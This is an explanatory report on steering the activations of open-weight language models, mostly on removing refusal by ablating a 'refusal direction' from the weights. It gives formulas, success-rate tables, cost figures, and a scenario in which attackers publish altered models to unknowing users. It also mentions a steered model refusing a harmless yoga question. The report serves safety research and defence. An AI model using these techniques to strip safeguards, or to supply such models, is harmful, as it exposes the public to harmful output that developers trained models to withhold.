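# Steering the internal activations of open-weight language models: effects on refusals and memorised text

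## Open weights, activations and steering vectors

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. The person running the model finds a direction in those numbers that is associated with some trait of the output, such as a cheerful tone or the refusal of a request, and then adds or subtracts some of that direction. This requires no retraining, but it does require access to the model's internals. Users of a hosted chatbot lack that access, but anyone can get it with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to download, run and alter. Researchers developed steering to understand and control models, and many still use it that way. The same methods can weaken the refusals that a developer trained into a model, and they may also change how much training text the model repeats.

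### What a release of weights hands over

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes on disk and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

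Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and training pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access, from models that only the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases that include weights, data and code. The weights are enough for steering, because anyone who has them and can run the model can also read and change every intermediate number it computes, without knowing what the developer trained it on.

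Users of a hosted chatbot can only send and receive text, while the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and repair the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are released, users can trivially disable any filter that ships with them, nobody can monitor use centrally, and the developer cannot recall the model. OpenAI could return its hosted model GPT-4o to an earlier version in April 2025, after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic, but it cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer trace misuse to its source or make sure that generated text carries a label. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it cannot revoke access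 after release, and that some businesses that want the protections of its hosted products will have to rebuild them.

So the only safeguard in the weights file is the behaviour the model learned in training, and anyone who has the file can change that too.

### Layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In gpt-oss-120b it holds 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers. Inside each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on, as the definition in Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal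 in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, makes plain (in slightly simplified form):

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the lists for earlier tokens)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

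This additive design largely explains why steering can be so simple. An outside vector added to the running total has the same form as a layer's contribution, and the later layers process it along with everything else. The model computes activations afresh for each text, whereas its weights stay the same between runs.

### How refusals and memorised text get into a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline them, so developers train it further to do both. The developers of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied used either fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, or preference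 optimisation, which makes the answers that raters prefer more probable. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. After such training, the model assigns high probability to the opening words of a refusal when it receives a harmful request.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but does not necessarily erase what it learned earlier. If the knowledge remains, refusal is the only barrier left in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so some developers try to keep it out of the training data. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. Others try unlearning, which is training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a finished model.

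A model has memorised training text when the text is stored in its weights and the model can reproduce it. Regurgitation is the output of memorised text, word for word or nearly so. Pretraining mostly favours general patterns, but storing the exact wording of a frequently repeated passage also helps the model predict well. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that larger models memorise more and that passages with few duplicates are seldom memorised. In one comparison it cites, models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data.

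Repetition in the training data does not fully explain copying, though. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports on 1,767 unprompted outputs from Comma, an open model trained on the Common Pile, that each contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. The first 50 tokens of each output's longest copied passage appeared in the training data at least a hundred times in 40% of cases and exactly once in 18%.

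Models also differ considerably in how much training text they reproduce. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested a multilingual model on 965 of its own training documents. Given half of a document, the model mostly continued in different words. One exception was an Estonian medical text that had appeared at least five times in the training data, not counting translations. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation, even of planted book passages that the model was trained on 128 times, after using a training objective that leaves some tokens out of the scoring. These tests measure what a model outputs under fairly ordinary prompting. A passage that the model doesn't reproduce may still be stored in the weights, and it would take separate experiments to find out whether changing the activations would make the model output it.

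### From a pair of prompts to a direction

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They recorded a model's activations at one layer for the word "Love" and subtracted those for "Hate". The difference is a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from activations to change a model's behaviour. When they added a multiple of it while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because", the model produced a declaration of love instead of an insult. A vector for weddings, added to the older model GPT-2-XL at the best layer, raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

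Earlier methods of altering activations relied on a separate classifier or ran a new gradient-descent search for every vector, whereas the method of Turner and colleagues needed only one subtraction. They wanted to reach abilities that models have but ordinary prompts fail to bring out, a gap they called the elicitation overhang. In principle, the method could work just as well on behaviour that a developer has deliberately trained a model not to show.

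Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the wider field its name in *Representation Engineering*. Representation engineering means reading and changing a model's behaviour through directions in its activations. They proposed it as a way to make models more transparent, with honesty, power-seeking and memorisation among the sample applications. To read honesty, they instructed a model to be honest in some cases and dishonest in others, then looked for the direction that separated the two. They could then classify new cases with over 90% accuracy. To control behaviour, they changed the activations along such a direction. This also tests whether the direction affects the behaviour, because changing the activations along a direction that is only correlated with a behaviour will not alter it.

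The usual reason for treating a concept as a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions, or nearly so. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. In older systems that represent each word as a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", and simple linear classifiers can recover parts of speech and named entities from the activations of transformers. But they find much better support for the weak form of the hypothesis (some features are linear) than for the strong form (all of them are), and cite a game-playing model that seems to encode the state of the board in a non-linear way. Networks also appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, so directions overlap, and side effects are to be expected because a push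 along one direction may change several concepts at once.

A single pair of prompts is a noisy guide, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. The standard remedy is to average over many texts, a line of development that *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces from activation addition onwards. The simplest version is difference-in-means. Take a set of texts A with some trait and a set B without it, and compute

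v = (mean activation over A) − (mean activation over B).

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues did this with harmful and harmless requests and found a refusal direction. Removing this direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to represent one recognisable concept.

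### Adding and removing a direction

Given a direction, there are two basic things to do with it. Addition shifts an activation x by a chosen amount:

x′ = x + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. It uses a unit vector r, which is the direction rescaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (r·x) r

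Here r·x is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. It measures how far x extends along r.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (2, 1) for texts with some trait and (1.4, 0.2) for texts without it. The difference-in-means is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so it can serve as both v and r. The dot product of the activation (2, 1) with r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation therefore subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Adding the vector three times to the original activation instead gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4) and raises the component along r from 2 to 5.

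The other average, (1.4, 0.2), has a component of 1 along r, so ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), the same point to which it moved (2, 1). Because the two averages now coincide, later layers can no longer separate the groups by this direction. Addition would keep the gap between the groups the same size, since subtracting v once would move (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2) and (1.4, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.6).

The example also shows a weakness of ablation. The two groups normally have values of 2 and 1 along this direction, but ablation sets both to 0, a value neither group had. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues more generally that nothing guarantees the new activation is meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation. That model is not a transformer, so it may be an unusual case. Unlike ablation, addition can be made stronger or weaker by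 changing a, but somebody must choose a, and too large a value pushes activations far outside their usual range.

In a real model, the lists hold thousands of numbers, but the formulas stay the same. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer, across all tokens, but ablate the direction at every layer so that the model never represents it.

### Temporary changes and permanent edits

Everything so far happens while the model runs. The file of weights stays as it was, and when the extra step stops, the original behaviour returns. Ablation can also go into the weights themselves. Parts of a transformer write to the residual stream by multiplying their input by a matrix W, and Arditi and colleagues edit each such matrix as follows:

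W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The edit ablates r from every column of the matrix. In the toy example, a column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). The matrix's output is always a weighted sum of its columns, so if no column has a component along r, no output does either. Arditi and colleagues show that the edit is mathematically equivalent to ablation during the run, provided that it covers everything that writes to the residual stream.

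The equivalence matters in practice because the edited matrix adds no computation when the model runs, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes. An edited model is also an ordinary file, which people can copy and run without steering software or any knowledge of how steering works. A model whose weights someone has edited to remove a refusal direction is commonly called an abliterated model.

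A constant steering vector can also become part of a saved model, as long as the model has a bias in the right place. A bias is a stored list of numbers that a layer adds every time, so it can hold a·v. A weight matrix multiplies its input, so it cannot add the same amount for every input. The literature seems to disagree about this, but the difference is mostly in wording. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* says that weights cannot absorb a constant offset, while *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a steering vector as equivalent to a change in a layer's bias.

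### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

| Method | What changes | What it takes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that the model reads | Suitable wording; open to any user | As long as the prompt is there |
| Steering during a run | The activations | The weights, and usually a set of contrasting texts | As long as the software applies it |
| Ablation in the weights | The weights, by a fixed formula | The weights and a direction | Until someone alters the file again |
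| Fine-tuning | The weights, by further training | Example answers and computing power, with the weights or a hosted fine-tuning service | Until someone alters the file again |

These methods overlap more than the table suggests, because a prompt also works by changing the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same response with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then trained a version of steering that sets its strength token by token. It outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on some benchmarks.

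Steering is also related to fine-tuning. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives steering vectors as first-order approximations of the weight changes that training produces. But fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requires gradient-based training, usually on examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues stress that their edit needs neither.

Steering has not yet beaten a well-written prompt as a general means of control. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two of Google's Gemma-2 models and found that prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or detection. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on models of the same family and also measured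 damage to fluency, task performance and safety. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without causing more side effects overall. Steering looks better when examples are scarce. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) varied the steering strength with the context and, with ten example answers per task, matched or exceeded two standard forms of lightweight fine-tuning.

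The two Gemma comparisons offer little reassurance about safeguards, because they mostly targeted ordinary concepts that a user can simply ask for, where prompting was likely to work well. Developers train models specifically so that prompts will not switch off refusal, but that training does not stop someone who holds the weights from changing the activations directly.

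## Experiments that switch refusal off

Since 2023, researchers have steered dozens of open-weight chat models into answering requests that the models would normally refuse. They usually measure the effect by the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In some early experiments, models went from answering almost none of these requests to answering most or all of them. Results vary more for newer models, and researchers now trust the measure less because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

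### Two attacks from 2023

Zou and colleagues shifted the activations of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta, along a direction for happiness, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. To find the direction for a concept such as happiness, they asked a model how much of that concept each of a series of texts contained, recorded its activations just before it answered, and fitted a linear model to them. The result is striking because happiness has no obvious link to safety, but it comes from a single model. Arditi and colleagues recount that Zou's team also increased refusals. Amplifying the model's representation of harmfulness made it refuse more harmful requests, even those that came with a jailbreak (wording designed to get round safety training).

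In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2023) set out to break safety training. They compared a model's activations for its normal output with those for the output of a "teacher", typically a model without safety training, and used the difference as a steering vector. They targeted four aspects of alignment, including truthfulness and toxicity. In their scenario, an attacker adds these vectors to a model, then offers it as an online service or publishes it on a model-sharing platform. Users who receive harmful output may not know that someone has altered the model.

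In 2023, Nina Panickssery and colleagues could use steering to change refusals in multiple-choice questions but not in longer answers, according to Arditi and colleagues. It was also unclear whether these results were common to chat models or peculiar to one or two.

### A refusal direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate difference-in-means directions at every layer and at several token positions. They then chose one candidate per model using another 32 instructions of each kind. They made sure that none of these instructions overlapped with the test requests.

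The first of two experiments tested whether the direction is necessary for refusal. The researchers ablated it at every layer while each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. After ablation, refusals fell and the models produced unsafe answers.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal by adding it while the models answered 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

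The experiments show that the direction has a causal role in refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might represent a concept such as harm or danger. Why a single direction is enough is a separate question about how safety training changes a model.

### The effect of the system prompt

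To compare their method with other jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the weights of six models and tested them on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. HarmBench's classifier labelled each attack a success or a failure. Under HarmBench's rules, each model runs with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, but the researchers also tested the models without it.

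| Model | Unedited, plain request | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a very large difference for the Llama-2 models. Their prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, whereas Qwen's is minimal. However, further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's content alone does not explain the gap between the two model families, and that they may respond differently to system prompts in general.

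The last column is the more realistic one for open-weight models, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can delete the system prompt, while a user of a hosted service cannot.

The edit also compared well with the best prompt-based attacks. One of these, GCG, searches for a string of characters to append to a request. With the default system prompt in place, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests to Llama-2 7B and 79.5% of those to Qwen 7B. But it must repeat the search for every request, whereas a single edit to the weights applies to all of them.

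### Cost and side effects in 2024

Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method can jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They argue that this makes jailbreaking only slightly easier, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, though that takes more preparation.

The researchers also tested the edited models on standard benchmarks to see whether the attack had damaged their other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on two tests of knowledge (MMLU and ARC) and one of school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. For most of the 13 models, every change was within the margin of error. Ablation also did less than methods that add a vector to make the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

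TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception, with scores in the largest models falling by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which a chat model might well decline to discuss. A change to refusal would therefore plausibly affect the score, so the fall need not mean that the model has lost knowledge.

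Arditi and colleagues present these results as proof that such a direction exists, not as a careful study of how best to find it. They warn that the finding may not extend to untested models, especially larger ones, and that each of their coherence measures is flawed in some way. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### What string matching and automated judges miss

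Arditi and colleagues gave every answer in their main experiment two automatic scores. First, a program searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counted any answer containing one as a refusal. Second, Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to detect harmful content, labelled the answer safe or unsafe. They used both because searching for phrases does not show whether an answer makes sense or contains anything harmful.

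Different measures of compliance can give very different results for the same set of responses. Suppose an edited model responds to 100 harmful requests. Ten responses contain a stock apology, but four of those help anyway. Of the other 90, ten decline in unusual words, 15 are nonsense and 65 try to help. String matching would put the compliance rate at 90%, although the model tried to help in only 69 cases. If 40 of those 69 answers were accurate enough to use, the rate of usable answers, which matters most for safety, would be 40%.

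*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared string matching with WildGuard, a language model that labels refusals, on 42 edited models. When the string matcher read only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the two methods gave nearly the same average refusal rate, but for individual models they differed by 7 percentage points on average, and either could be higher. When the string matcher read the whole answer, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, because models often put warnings and disclaimers late in answers that otherwise comply. String matching can therefore also make an attack look weaker than it is.

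Editing a model seems to make the problem worse. Young found that agreement between the two measures was 0.73 for unedited models and 0.39 for edited ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between WildGuard and a second language-model judge was much higher, at 0.82, but the two judges may make the same mistakes. No person checked the labels, and nobody has validated WildGuard on the output of edited models.

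In the human checks that exist, language-model judges agreed with people more closely than string matching did. For SORRY-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that Young cites, Tinghao Xie and colleagues measured how well several methods agreed with human labels, using the same scale. String matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and judges fine-tuned for the task about 0.81.

Better scoring schemes also use more than two categories. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) had a judge sort answers into refusals, full responses and "non-responses", which are either incoherent or neither refuse nor address the request. In 85% of 750 cases, six human raters agreed with the judge about whether the attack had succeeded. StrongREJECT, an automated scorer that several groups use, scores each answer from 0 to 1, partly on how specific and convincing it is.

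### Why fewer refusals need not mean competent help

Even a perfect refusal detector would not show how good the answers are. Of the answers that WildGuard did not label as refusals in Young's four main pairs of models, the HarmBench classifier labelled about 75% harmful. About two thirds of all the non-refusals reached the experiment's length limit, so the classifiers often assessed only the start of an answer.

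Studies that score the quality of the work find a wider gap between agreeing to a task and doing it well. Young reports that Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026) removed a single vector from a model and tested it on security tasks. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the task score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Cristina Carleo and colleagues (2026) found that edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success depended on model size.

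Because harmful answers are difficult to grade, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues (2025) used models trained to refuse harmless subjects, where answers are easy to mark. According to Young's summary, jailbreaks cut the accuracy of these models by up to 92%. This figure is for jailbreaks in general, not specifically for steering.

One study suggests that steering changes a model's dispositions more readily than it supplies facts. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, none of which was refusal. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting scored 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, which require specific knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, although the trials included very strong steering.

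An edit that removes refusal will not add knowledge of chemistry or hacking to a weak model. But if a capable model already has that knowledge, and its scores on ordinary tests hardly change after the edit, there is little reason to expect its harmful answers to be much worse than its harmless ones. The experiments mostly leave this untested, because none of the scores above measures whether a person could carry out what an answer describes.

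### Reasoning models

In the chat models of 2024, whether to refuse or comply had to be determined before the first word of the answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought first, so this can be determined at many more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four of them: gpt-oss-20b and three smaller models trained to reason by imitating a larger model's output.

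They first tested whether the chain of thought affects refusal. For each request, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers to the same request from different chains, so the chain influences whether the model refuses. For requests where the chain clearly decided the outcome, its opening sentences often did so in one of the imitating models, whereas the decision formed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b.

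Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the 2024 ablation experiment. They tried two versions of the refusal direction, one computed from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the reasoning. On 487 held-out requests, some harmful and some borderline, gpt-oss-20b refused 93.4% before ablation. After ablation it refused 3.5% with one version and 7.0% with the other. The other three models refused between 30% and 60% before ablation and between 0.4% and 10% after.

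Those figures look much like the 2024 results, but a harder test gave more varied results. On 24 requests that all four models had consistently refused, the average StrongREJECT score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the version of the direction. Both extremes came from the same model. For gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.52 and 0.56.

Ablation also did more damage to general ability in these models than in earlier ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the ablated models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning problems. Scores fell in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. With one version of the direction, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 40% of its outputs, compared with 2.4% before the change, because it fell into endless loops or wrote gibberish. The outputs it did finish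 scored highly for compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than in earlier chat models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the single MLP in each layer with several smaller networks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for every token, so different experts process different tokens. This might have made steering harder, since no single set of experts handles every request.

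Marbut and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for three mixture-of-experts models and subtracted it while the models answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The table shows how often the judge recorded a full response before and after steering.

| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer prompt with safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10% → 94% | 0% → 66% | 0% → 83% |
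| Mixtral 8x7B | 46% → 92% | 8% → 77% | 6% → 77% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 64% → 90% | 35% → 94% | 52% → 93% |

The two safety prompts helped the first two models but did not restore their refusals. OLMoE is a weaker test, because it answered many harmful requests without any steering. Marbut and colleagues also built vectors from the output of one expert at a time. The best of these achieved 78% of the full vector's effect on average, but only 54% when restricted to the layer and token position that worked best for the full vector. Refusal in these models seems to be spread unevenly over several places.

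Not every attempt to switch off refusal in gpt-oss-20b has succeeded. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried several directions. One reversed 4% of the refusals in a held-out set, another reversed none, and a third stopped refusals only by making the output incoherent. In the same study, ablation had its usual effect on OLMo-3-7B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. It cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and barely changed the model's judgements about right and wrong.

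Three groups reached quite different results on the same model. They computed their refusal directions from different data, used different test requests and scored the answers differently. Marbut and colleagues also subtracted a vector, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used ablation. The failures show that a refusal direction is not always easy to find, but they are weak evidence that a model is secure, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

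### Models released in 2025 and 2026

If safety training has improved, refusals should be harder to remove from newer models. The developer of one removal method has reported that ablating a single direction increasingly fails on them. In November 2026, Young tested whether newer models are more resistant by comparing an older and a newer release from each of four model families, and a pair of smaller Qwen models. Young applied several edits to each model, with the same limits on search effort and on how far the model's predictions for harmless prompts could drift. Most of the edits removed one or more directions. One, called arbitrary-rank ablation, used optimisation to fit changes to the weights without looking for a direction.

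The table gives WildGuard's refusal rates on 972 harmful requests. The last column shows the range across the different edits.

| Model | Released | Refusals before editing | Refusals after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 77% | 4–47% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 90% | 14–74% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2024 | 88% | 27–74% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 89% | 1–90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2025 | 83% | 4–34% |
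| Olmo-3.1-32B | 2025 | 84% | 11–68% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 2024 | 56% | 4–33% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2025 | 74% | 4–29% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to change than their predecessors. After the direction-based edits, Olmo-3.1 kept 37 percentage points more of its refusals than its predecessor did, whereas the newer Mistral model kept about 1 point fewer. The newer Qwen and Gemma models kept 11 and 5 points more, respectively, but these differences were small enough to be chance variation between runs. Gemma's increase came entirely from a collection of requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma was slightly easier to change.

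Removing a difference-in-means direction, the technique closest to that of 2024, did not reduce Gemma-4-31B's refusals, which went from 89.3% of requests to 90.1%. Arbitrary-rank ablation reduced them to 0.6%. An auditor who tried only the first technique might have wrongly declared the model robust.

Part of the resistance may come from architecture rather than safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each attention step and MLP before adding it to the residual stream. This rescaling can reintroduce the refusal direction after it has been ablated from the weights, so the ablation is incomplete. Adjusting one edit for the rescaling removed more refusals from all four models. On Gemma-4-31B, however, the adjusted edit lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 21 points and the score on one programming test by 53.

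That was an extreme case. Across the 42 main edited models, the change in average benchmark score ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, so most edits did little harm to general ability. However, Young ran all of these tests with reasoning switched off, and the damage that Yamaguchi and colleagues found appeared on tasks that rely on reasoning.

The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each figure for the larger models rests on one run of an automated search. When Young repeated the search on the two small Qwen models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. The limits on effort and drift also kept the edits from removing more refusals. Several edited versions that other people had already published refused less than Young's best versions of the same models: 1.4% against 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.7% against 10.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B, with average benchmark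 scores within a point of the originals. The refusal rates in the table are therefore upper bounds on what would remain after a more determined attempt.

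## Why a small change can remove refusal

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why such a small edit can remove a trained behaviour. Refusal may depend on a single direction in the activations, or it may depend on several. Models may represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so that an edit can remove the decision without changing how the model represents harmfulness. Or safety training may have changed little more than the first few words of an answer. More than one explanation can be true, but they lead to different expectations about attack and defence.

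| Explanation | Implication for removing refusal | Implication for defence |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Removing it should end refusals of every kind | Refusal must depend on more of the network |
| Several directions, or a cone of them | Many different edits should work, and removing one direction may leave others intact | Protecting a single direction is not enough |
| Separate harmfulness and refusal | Refusal can disappear while the activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones | Refusal should be tied to the harmfulness signal, or a monitor should read that signal directly |
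| Shallow alignment | Getting past the opening words should be enough | The model must learn to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer |

### One direction or several

In each model, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency, but other directions may pass them too. Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, that harmful requests produce (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0), and that later layers trigger a refusal whenever the two numbers add up to more than 3. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), which adds up to 2, so the model complies. The model also complies if we remove (0, 1), which leaves (2, 0), or any direction between the two. Adding enough of any of these directions to (0, 0) causes a refusal.

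Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found families of such directions in real models. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusals when added and stop them when removed, with little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then searched for whole cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

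r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. The λ's cannot be negative because a reversed direction would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest of these directions became much less effective, especially in smaller models.

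A cone does not prove that refusal has several mechanisms. In the toy example, a range of directions works even though the later layers compute only one sum. Removing one direction can also affect another, even if the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

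Several directions met this condition and still affected refusal, though each further one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which is the best evidence that they do different things. However, the researchers trained all the directions toward the same example answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed more distinct mechanisms.

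Most recently, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably by adding or removing one, two, three or five at a time in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough, and more brought little improvement. They also computed directions in three different ways. All three worked in the Qwen model and two worked in the Llama model. This agrees with the cone results, which showed that one direction is enough and that different directions can each work alone. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) likewise found no meaningful safety benefit in treating refusal as more than one-dimensional.

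### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, beyond their abilities or ruled out by a system prompt, and the single-direction explanation accounts for these refusals less well. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate difference-in-means directions for 11 sets of requests, from hate speech to questions that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

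Adding almost any of these directions made the three models in the study refuse most requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Some directions produced mentions of safety or the law, while others produced reminders that the model is not human or brief expressions of confusion.

Removing a direction, by contrast, stopped less than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, tested on a mixed set of requests that the models had refused. Removing a direction computed from all 11 sets together stopped between 70% and 87%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the types of refusal share a common core but that each also has its own components. Sparse autoencoder features showed the same pattern, with a few active across many types of refusal and many others tied to particular subjects or styles.

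Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety-derived direction nearly ended safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the other types in place. This is hard to reconcile with their results on the mixed set, where intervening on their main safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, so the exact figures need some caution.

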